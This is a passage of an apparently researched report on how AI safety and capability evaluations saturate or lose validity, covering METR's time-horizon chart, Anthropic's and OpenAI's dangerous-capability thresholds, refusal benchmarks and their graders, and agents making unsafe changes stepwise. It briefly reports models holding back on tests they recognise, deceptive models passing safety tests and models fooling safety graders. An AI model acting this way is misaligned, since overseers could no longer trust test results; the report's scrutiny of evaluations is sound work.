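Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference with data from inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal, models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam derived these horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability, not from METR's own measurements of the same models. But even if that conversion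 made the horizons three times too long, a gap of more than tenfold would remain. The horizon is therefore weak evidence about how much of a company's work AI can do, as it was when METR introduced it.

### The warning and its readers

Over a few releases, the time horizon lost validity for one purpose, measuring how long a task the best models could handle. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon more than twice as long.

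METR first warned of this problem in January, before the estimate for Opus 4.6. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) repeated that the original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and the May notice gave users a specific limit. Detection did not lag, so a moved reference point has nothing to explain here. METR's chart also made the problem visible in a way that a bare score of 98% would not, because the published confidence intervals widen as fewer tasks remain that a model fails.

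METR lacked replacement tasks. Its new tasks came more than six months after the May notice, long enough for horizons to grow more than threefold at the rate it later reported. In May it also had no estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR prioritizes measurements that help people assess the risks of autonomous AI, so the gap affected risk assessment as well as forecasts.

Some of the press repeated the warning. In February, Coast FM put it in the headline of *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), but also equated a doubled horizon with AI becoming "twice as good". In April, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. Faisal's November headline referred to "a week's worth" of work, although 27 hours is about three and a half working days. In the article, Faisal did explain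 that most of the human times were estimates.

Many people saw the chart without an accompanying article. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI would soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

It is harder to tell whether the warning reached policymakers. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on the chart's lessons for AI policy, calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a major review of research on AI's capabilities and risks. It says some researchers dispute the method and one of the chart's creators has answered them. But a policymaker could accept that answer without knowing that the method had run short of tasks.

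## Dangerous-capability tests: when models stop failing them

METR's time horizon informs debate about AI risk, but no company has to change its plans when the horizon doubles. Developers do use the results of dangerous-capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Many of these are rule-out tests, in which evaluators give a model an easier task than the dangerous one they are worried about, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment, which anyone making a virus would have to be able to do. If the model fails, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. If it passes, they can no longer rule the ability out, but they haven't shown that the model is dangerous, since plenty of virologists can troubleshoot an experiment without being able to build a weapon.

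Suppose a developer tests 100 models, and 20 of them could really help someone build a weapon. The test is easy enough that 19 of those 20 pass. Only eight of the 80 harmless models pass, because models in general are still weak. Of the 73 models that fail, only one is dangerous. A few years later, 72 of the 80 harmless models pass as well. Of the 91 models that now pass, 19 are dangerous, which is 21%. The developer's estimate before the test was 20%, so a pass barely changes it.

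A developer can hardly miss it when a model starts passing a rule-out test. To justify a release with such a test, somebody has to write that the model failed it, so once the model passes, the company needs another justification. A loss of validity is easier to miss while models still fail the test, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. It may recognize the test and hold back, or the testers may not bring out its full ability. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts.

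### The rule Anthropic started with

Anthropic has published more about its use of such tests than most companies, and its record shows what happens when models start to pass them. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each required, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

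According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In March 2025, it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below.

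The move from fixed tests to argument therefore began well before Anthropic reported that models had outgrown most of its tests. The argument still had to meet a demanding standard. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025, Anthropic could release a model without stronger safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

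### From tests to a staff survey

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to strain this rule. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports many biological tests, including virology tasks, attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, and a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. *AI and Biological Risk* notes that Anthropic had set the danger level for that trial at a fivefold improvement and the model's help fell below it. Anthropic still applied its stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

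In this case the rule worked as a cautious person would want, because the company acted as if the danger were real even though the evidence was ambiguous.

The harder case was AI research, where the fear is that models could speed up their own development beyond anyone's control. Anthropic's lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.5* that keeping the model under ASL-3 had been a non-trivial decision, and that Anthropic expected to treat future models as ASL-4 for autonomy in practice.

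Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had saturated most of the company's automated evaluations, so that "they no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy" (quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice*, 2026). One task was to speed up a program, with a threshold of 100 times the original speed. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Opus 4.6 reached 427 times with experimental software around it. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

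Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, mainly on the basis of a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said the model couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job, as many as one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed. The staff could also all have made the same mistake.

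METR (2026) criticized the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options in its original review, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but based this on evidence from after the release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the original evidence alone.

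Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model also saturated Anthropic's hacking tests. This had no formal consequence because the current policy has no threshold for hacking.

### Comparisons with the previous model

More of the tests became too easy for Anthropic's next models. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that many tests were saturated and that the company put less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on judging the overall risk.

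| Model | Subject | State of the tests | What Anthropic relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biology | Could not rule out the ASL-3 threshold | ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI research | Mostly saturated | Survey of 16 staff |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Hacking | Saturated | No threshold to apply |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Biology and AI research | Many saturated | Judgment of overall risk |
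| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Biology | Modest difference from Mythos 5.1 | Comparison with Mythos 5.1 and known weaknesses |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | AI research | At or slightly above Mythos 5.1 | Comparison, and measures of the pace of development |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Biology | No published pass mark | Trials with expert teams |

From May 2026, Anthropic often cleared a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 based its conclusion on the model being no more capable than the company's best model. In June, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not reach the research threshold because it scored below Mythos 5, and in July it compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5.

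This reasoning is sound when the new model is weaker. If Mythos 5 is below a threshold and Sonnet 5 is less capable, Sonnet 5 must be below it too. The reasoning fails when the new model is slightly stronger. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the company has cleared a model at 90. Successors at 94, 98 and 102 are each only slightly stronger than the one before, but the last is above the threshold.

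Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 comes close to this. Anthropic described the model's research ability as at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1, and its biological results as only modestly different. But Anthropic had been unsure about the models it used for comparison. In June, it called the decision on whether Mythos 5 could help create novel biological weapons much less clear than for earlier models, and in September it made the same decision about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The same uncertainty applies to the next model if it is cleared by comparison with them.

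But Anthropic did keep some standards fixed. It had listed weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered enough to keep a model below the novel-weapons threshold, and it confirmed that Opus 5.5 still had several of them. It also judged that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers.

By November, Anthropic was also running trials with experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, teams worked on a problem about phages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 13 of the 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

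Such trials are stronger evidence than a quiz. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks studies of what people achieve with AI above tests of the AI alone, and puts theoretical arguments at the bottom. In biology, the evidence therefore improved in one respect as the tests stopped being informative. In AI research, by contrast, Anthropic replaced a measurement with an opinion survey.

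### When the thresholds changed

Anthropic also revised the thresholds themselves, and it made several of these changes when models were close to reaching them. That timing makes the changes harder to accept as just better definitions.

| Change | Date | How close the models were |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for entry-level research and dramatic acceleration | 31 March 2025 | Ten months before Anthropic reported trouble ruling out the lower one |
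| Rewritten policy, now without the entry-level threshold | 24 February 2026 | Two weeks after that report |
| Novel-weapons threshold revised | 26 May 2026 | Two weeks before the release of Mythos 5 |
| Acceleration threshold narrowed | 8 July 2026 | One week before the date at which METR thinks models may have crossed it |

The most striking change came in February. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the entry-level threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, similar to the one it would have had to publish if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. In the current version, the research threshold is met only if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if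 the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that probably include automation.

The burden of proof also moved. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. The new research threshold counts as crossed if Anthropic determines it has been. The wording used to favor stronger safeguards in ambiguous cases and now favors proceeding without them.

It is harder to say whether the novel-weapons threshold became looser. In March 2025 the threshold was a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program. Now it is a model that could replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Replacing a specialist sounds harder than helping a program, but the new wording also covers smaller groups, such as a well-funded team with recent PhDs. Anthropic said it wanted to track the threat more closely.

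The July change concerned a real ambiguity. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual speed, but AI tools brought it back to normal. The tools would have doubled the pace, yet nobody would observe an acceleration. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect a runaway one. That argument is reasonable, but the decision also made the threshold harder to reach just as models approached it.

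### Is 1.97 less than two?

The new research threshold does at least include a number again. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document, where it put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

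METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR then made its own estimate that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. That range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below two. Under the approach it took with Opus 4, Anthropic would have treated the threshold as crossed because it couldn't rule that out. It did not do so for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz objected.

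Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, so the public learned that the measurement was close to the threshold but not why.

### OpenAI and the High rating

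OpenAI faced a similar problem with hacking. Its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it had in mind when it commissioned SWE-bench Verified, rates a model High if the model could help with tasks such as complex intrusions or finding unknown software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores on capture-the-flag hacking puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

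OpenAI still rated the November model below High, but warned that it expected the rapid improvement to continue. It gave GPT-5.2-Codex the same rating. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but "cannot rule out the possibility". In March, OpenAI extended the safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

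People can easily confuse a model that is High with one that might be. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity, but also reports the company's statement that it lacked definitive evidence. OpenAI has sometimes had firmer grounds. It reported that the biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 met its threshold for High in biology and chemistry, which is a positive finding rather than a failure to rule out High capability.

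OpenAI's cyber decision resembles Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. Both companies found that they could no longer rely on their tests for reassurance, said so at release, and switched on safeguards they had prepared. Having those safeguards ready made precaution easier. For automated AI research, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers protect their models from even the best-resourced attackers and from malicious insiders, including their own chief executive. Acting on a false alarm there would be much more burdensome, which may explain why Anthropic wanted stronger evidence before calling the threshold crossed.

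### What outside testers see

Passing a dangerous-capability test doesn't show that a model is dangerous in practice, and outside researchers have questioned whether the tests measure the right thing. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for experiments with proper controls and realistic conditions in place of assessments without a sound theory behind them. In Epoch AI's article on biorisk tests, Ho and Berg found that public benchmarks saturate quickly, that what this implies about the risk is uncertain, and that existing tests don't fully answer the most skeptical critics. Epoch AI also couldn't tell where Anthropic's fivefold danger level had come from, and a precise threshold offers little protection if nobody can explain why it was chosen.

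The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in use. Better tests would narrow the gap, but the testers Axios interviewed in July 2026 described how hard such tests are to make. Some had days to examine a model instead of the weeks they used to have. Many had to share a single connection with a usage limit, so they couldn't run large tests.

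Cost is another obstacle. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, built from serious flaws that nobody had published. One such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying fifty would cost $2.5 million to $5 million.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said many of these problems arise because companies give testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another testing organization, questioned the timing of the tests, because a capable and badly behaved model could do harm during training or internal testing, before the company has decided whether to release it.

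### Unnoticed or accepted?

Anthropic's record offers the best case so far for creeping normality. Each step looks reasonable beside the one before: arguments are more flexible than fixed tests, a staff survey is better than a saturated benchmark, an overall judgment can take in more than a survey, and comparing a new model with one already in use is practical. Yet in 2023 Anthropic had committed to specified tests with a safety margin, and by early 2026 it was clearing a model on the opinions of 16 employees. Mowshowitz wrote that "The frog continues to boil" in his review of the biological results for Mythos 5.2.

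Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) offers a rival explanation, the normalization of deviance. It uses the records of the official inquiry to explain the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but in 1981 engineers found a burned seal after a flight. They investigated, calculated that a seal could survive worse damage, and accepted the risk. When seals came back from later flights with more damage, the engineers judged it against the damage they had already accepted.

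NASA's engineers measured the damage, discussed it and recorded it in formal reviews before each flight. If Anthropic's staff had experienced creeping normality, we would expect to find no mention of the falling standard of proof in its documents, and we would expect staff to be surprised when someone compared the old and new versions. If they had normalized a deviation, the documents should record each departure and the reasons for it, and cite earlier decisions to support later ones.

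The documents fit the second description much better. Anthropic warned that its research tests were nearing saturation, announced that they had saturated when it released Opus 4.6, and keeps a public changelog of every revision to its policy. It detected the saturation with almost no delay. The comparisons with earlier models also resemble the way engineers judged new damage by comparing it with earlier damage.

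Developers would reply that they weren't accepting a deviation. An expired test can't protect anyone, and experts can at least revise their judgment in light of new evidence. Developers can also point to their precautions. Anthropic kept its expanded biological safeguards on its public models while it was uncertain about novel weapons, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.3-Codex without proof that it was dangerous. After incidents in hacking tests, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. That counts against a close parallel with NASA, whose engineers became more comfortable with burned seals as flights succeeded.

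The precautions had gaps, though. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Constantin (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The contractors weren't anonymous members of the public, but the filters could not make up for an uncertain test in those exchanges.

Under the test Barkett and colleagues proposed, revising a policy because of competitors suggests normalization rather than learning. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is some evidence of normalization. Anthropic said it would no longer promise to keep its own risks acceptable regardless of what others did, because a careful company that paused alone could leave the field to careless ones. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. The later revisions cite problems with the definitions, and the published evidence can't show whether the approaching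 models also influenced those revisions.

According to the dated record, people at Anthropic saw that the tests could no longer rule out danger and decided to continue based on other evidence. At least for AI research, that is closer to Vaughan's account than to the boiling-frog explanation. In biology and hacking, both companies mostly strengthened their safeguards once the tests could no longer rule out danger, so there was less deviation to normalize.

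Creeping normality remains a risk for people who read only the latest results. The estimate of how much work Mythos 5.2 saved rose from 8.4 days to 15 in under two months. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it. If Anthropic had named a limit in September, readers in November could have checked whether 15 days exceeded it.

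## Safety benchmarks where a perfect score looks like success

When a model starts passing a dangerous-capability test, its developer needs a new argument for releasing it. On many other safety benchmarks, such as those that test whether a model refuses harmful requests, avoids stereotypes or gives truthful answers, the developer hopes for a high score. Engineers want harder problems once scores on a coding benchmark reach 99%, so that they can tell which model is best. But when a model scores 99% on a refusal benchmark, it is easy to conclude that the model is safe, and the developer can announce that without a harder test.

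Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, its August 2025 report on the model's tests, gives a typical result. Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that the new model "more reliably refuses" them. That is a fair reading, since the share of harmful responses fell by more than half and the difference exceeds the margins of error, but the result covers only requests like those in the test.

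A safety test can be valid even when everything passes it. Every new car should pass its brake test, and regulators don't make the test harder because all the cars pass. A refusal benchmark with high scores can still check that a new release hasn't become worse, but those scores are much weaker evidence that a model is safe in general.

Suppose a model refuses all 300 requests in a test. It could still fail on 1% of similar requests, since a model with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. At that failure rate, if attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

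Even a much larger test might not distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked whether a deceptive model would have produced the same good results that Anthropic reported for Claude 4. If so, the results aren't evidence against deception, however good they are.

### Requests, a scoring rule and a grader

A typical refusal benchmark has a list of harmful requests, a rule for what counts as an unsafe answer, and a grader that applies the rule. The grader is usually another language model, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers.

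Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much each part matters. They gave 13 openly available models the requests from five benchmarks whose categories of harm all come from AI companies' usage policies. They then scored every answer with all five benchmarks' rules and graders. The table shows the results for answers to requests from ForbiddenQuestions, one of the five benchmarks.

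| Rule and grader from | What counts as unsafe | Answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any real answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises ethical concerns | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | An answer that substantially breaks company policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | An answer with specific harmful details | About 12% |

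The answers were identical in every row, so an evaluator could have reported that either 3% or 88% of them were safe. The ForbiddenQuestions grader judged almost everything unsafe, which made it useless for comparing models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded it from their rankings. A grader that passed 97% of answers would have been equally uninformative, but its results would have looked good.

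Across the whole study, unsafe rates typically varied more when the researchers changed the scoring than when they changed the requests. This held for eight of the 13 models, but the researchers call the result suggestive because their sample was small. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under different combinations of scoring and requests. Some in the middle did not, and one model adapted for finance moved nine places.

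A model that refuses everything would get a perfect refusal score. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* therefore also measures whether a model answers harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

### How the parts age

Contamination affects refusal tests too, because a model trained on the published requests may learn to refuse only those and close copies.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University. On three of its four sets of harmful requests, average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Only the fourth set, HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still showed much difference between models. HELM Safety averages these four sets with a fifth dataset. If all five count equally, a 20-point gap on HarmBench changes the overall score by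 only four points.

HarmBench combines three types of item in one score. A quarter of the items are requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and a model's ability to do so depends largely on what it has memorized. Others are harmful requests, either made directly or placed inside a longer scenario. Stewart and colleagues found that a statistical model with a separate ability for each type predicted responses better than one with a single ability to refuse. Two models with the same HarmBench score may therefore fail in different ways. The finding applies to HELM's scoring of the test, which uses two model graders.

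A grader can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because newer models write differently from the ones researchers checked it on. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of answers could raise the share of harmful ones that a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate attacks made some graders pass every harmful answer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 graders and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their choice of the safer source by up to 98%. Larger graders weren't consistently harder to fool. Panels of graders did better, but even the best panel remained sensitive to wording.

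Graders can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites research in which models fooled safety graders with deceptive answers that sounded harmful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders judged translations and paraphrases of the same answer differently. These studies show how a grader could become less accurate as models change, but not how quickly that happens.

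### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety scores can get close to the maximum even if a developer does no safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for such tests by comparing safety scores with general ability. They combined results from 12 capability benchmarks into one weighted sum for each of 26 chat models. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the resulting score captured about 71% of it. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that both rank the models in the same order, and −100% means that the orders are opposite.

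| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text gives the answer | 77% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −31% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −37% |
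| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three safety tests tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for a company presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

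A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever caused the improvement. But a company can expect a higher TruthfulQA score just from training a larger model, so the score is poor evidence that the company has worked on safety. A high score on the sycophancy test would be stronger evidence, because more capable models tended to do worse on it.

Ren and colleagues also suspected that some tests had lost validity over time. One was ANLI, a set of language questions written to fool the best models of its day. They thought it might once have measured something distinct from capability, but among their newer models it correlated with capability at 81.5%. They didn't calculate the correlation for the earlier models, so the decline in validity is plausible but unproven.

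A larger study supports much of this. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models similarly. Capability benchmarks generally did, while benchmarks of refusal or bias often agreed weakly or disagreed. This difference was larger among models released since October 2024. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of their own kind. Desai and colleagues caution that a concept such as bias may have several parts, so weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad.

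They also found that whether a model graded the answers was a better predictor of which benchmarks agreed with each other than the benchmarks' subject was. Scoring can also distort a result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, and the scoring rule counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so the model would seem to know less about weapons than it does.

### What 210 benchmarks leave out

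*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of safety tests. The researchers classified 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks in predefined ways, while just two looked for risks that nobody had anticipated. Fixed data is used in 89% of the benchmarks, and 68% test single exchanges of one request and one response. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as indications rather than precise measurements.

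Another fault is that 79% of the benchmarks mainly report the share of tests passed, a measure that counts a rude joke and instructions for a weapon as equal failures. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principle for the distinctions.

A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues multiply the failure rate by the share of real conversations that involve the subject:

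estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku and a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last column below applies their formula to their data. (For violence and sexual content, the results printed in the paper don't match the formula.)

| Subject | Refusal rate | Requests per 100,000 | Not refused per 100,000 |
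|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

The model refused a higher share of requests about sexual content than about violence, but by this estimate it would comply with almost six times as many requests about sexual content. The calculation assumes that users' requests resemble those in the test, and it leaves out how much harm each answer could do. Still, it shows why models with equally high scores can comply with very different numbers of unsafe requests.

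*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, places such problems in a wider pattern by comparing benchmarks with the reward signals that developers use to train models. Both stand in for something harder to measure, so a developer can improve either one without improving what it stands for. Checking whether that has happened requires an independent measure, such as how the model behaves under attacks that weren't in its training or the original test.

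The survey correctly reports the saturation and validity figures from the studies of 60 and 445 benchmarks, but the original research supports some of its warnings better than others. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that model graders could agree with one another while drifting away from human judgment, but the grader experiments show that graders make errors, not that they drift over time. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) is a position paper arguing that inconsistent methods make safety results noisy and hard to compare.

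Ulurmak and Kurban also compare ten models. On a scale from 0 to 1, capability scores differed by only 0.06, while scores for resistance to 100 attempts at misuse differed by 0.37. They mark eight of the ten resistance scores as estimates in their list of sources, and they present the comparison as an illustration. It is better evidence that developers rarely publish such results than that models differ so widely in safety.

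### When the model can act

A chatbot can do harm only through what it writes, but an agent can also change files or settings. A grader that reads only the reply would pass an agent that writes something harmless while making a dangerous change.

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. In each of its 157 scenarios, an agent in a simulated office workspace receives a series of requests that starts with ordinary edits and later includes a risky one. Changes to the files persist between requests, and the agent fails only if it leaves a file in a state the designers had defined as unsafe.

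Nine models failed 44.4% of the time on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. Both are small, cheap models, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones. The models rejected only five of 1,020 harmless control requests, so the lower failure rates didn't come from refusing everything. When the researchers ran GPT-5.3 with different software around it, its failure rate fell to 3.8%, but it also did less of the harmless work, so someone who saw only the 3.8% would have mistaken some of that inactivity for safety.

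The frog in the title is the AI agent. The benchmark tests whether an agent goes along with a danger that arrives in steps, so it provides no evidence about whether evaluators overlook gradual changes in their tests. The average failure rate also doesn't show that the gradual approach caused the failures. To show that, researchers would have to compare this rate with the failure rate when the same risky request comes without any buildup.

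### How long developers kept the old tests

OpenAI noticed when scores on one of its safety tests neared the maximum. In April 2025, it reported that recent models did "very well" on its standard refusal test and also published results from a harder set. That July, OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that a standard test of prohibited content had become relatively saturated and "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety. It said it would stop publishing the results, but the *GPT-5* system card still included them in August, with the same warning. By March 2026, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card reported results from the replacement, called Production Benchmarks.

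OpenAI therefore replaced a saturated safety test, as developers usually do with saturated capability tests. It did not do so immediately, since it acknowledged in July that the saturation was already visible in earlier system cards. The new test also measures something different. According to the *GPT-5.6* system card, OpenAI built it around cases that existing models handled poorly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Readers can use them to compare models but not to estimate how often a model produces prohibited content.

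Anthropic made a similar change six months after it reported the 98.76% result, when it published a system card with a section of experimental, harder tests alongside the standard ones.

BBQ, the bias test in Ren and colleagues' table, stayed in use longer. In July 2024, Ren and colleagues warned that developers such as Google DeepMind were presenting results on its clear questions as evidence of safety, although the test's creators had included those questions only for comparison. Desai and colleagues later found that overall accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Their list shows that developers kept reporting it. Of the bias benchmarks they tracked, BBQ was the only one that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, 19 months after the warning. Anthropic's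 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included it too. The list doesn't show BBQ for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, so OpenAI may have dropped it, but the list doesn't include a reason.

A shifting baseline is a poor explanation for the delay over BBQ. Desai and colleagues found the same link between BBQ accuracy and reasoning in models released before and after October 2024, and they cite a 2023 study that had noticed it. BBQ accuracy therefore seems to have been doubtful evidence about bias for years, and people could have seen the problem without remembering an earlier state.

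Ownership may explain more, since OpenAI wrote its standard test and could replace it whenever it chose. No single organization can retire a shared public test such as BBQ for everyone. As with SWE-bench Verified, a company that drops the test loses a comparison with its competitors. HELM Safety does have an owner, but the release that Stewart and colleagues downloaded in June 2026 still included the three saturated datasets in its average.

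## Models that recognise a safety test

Even a broad safety test with a reliable grader can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. This problem, called evaluation awareness, differs from the other ways a test can lose validity because it depends on how the model interprets its situation. Researchers can't observe that interpretation directly, so they estimate it from what the model writes, how it answers questions, and its internal activity.

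### Remarks, questions and internal readings

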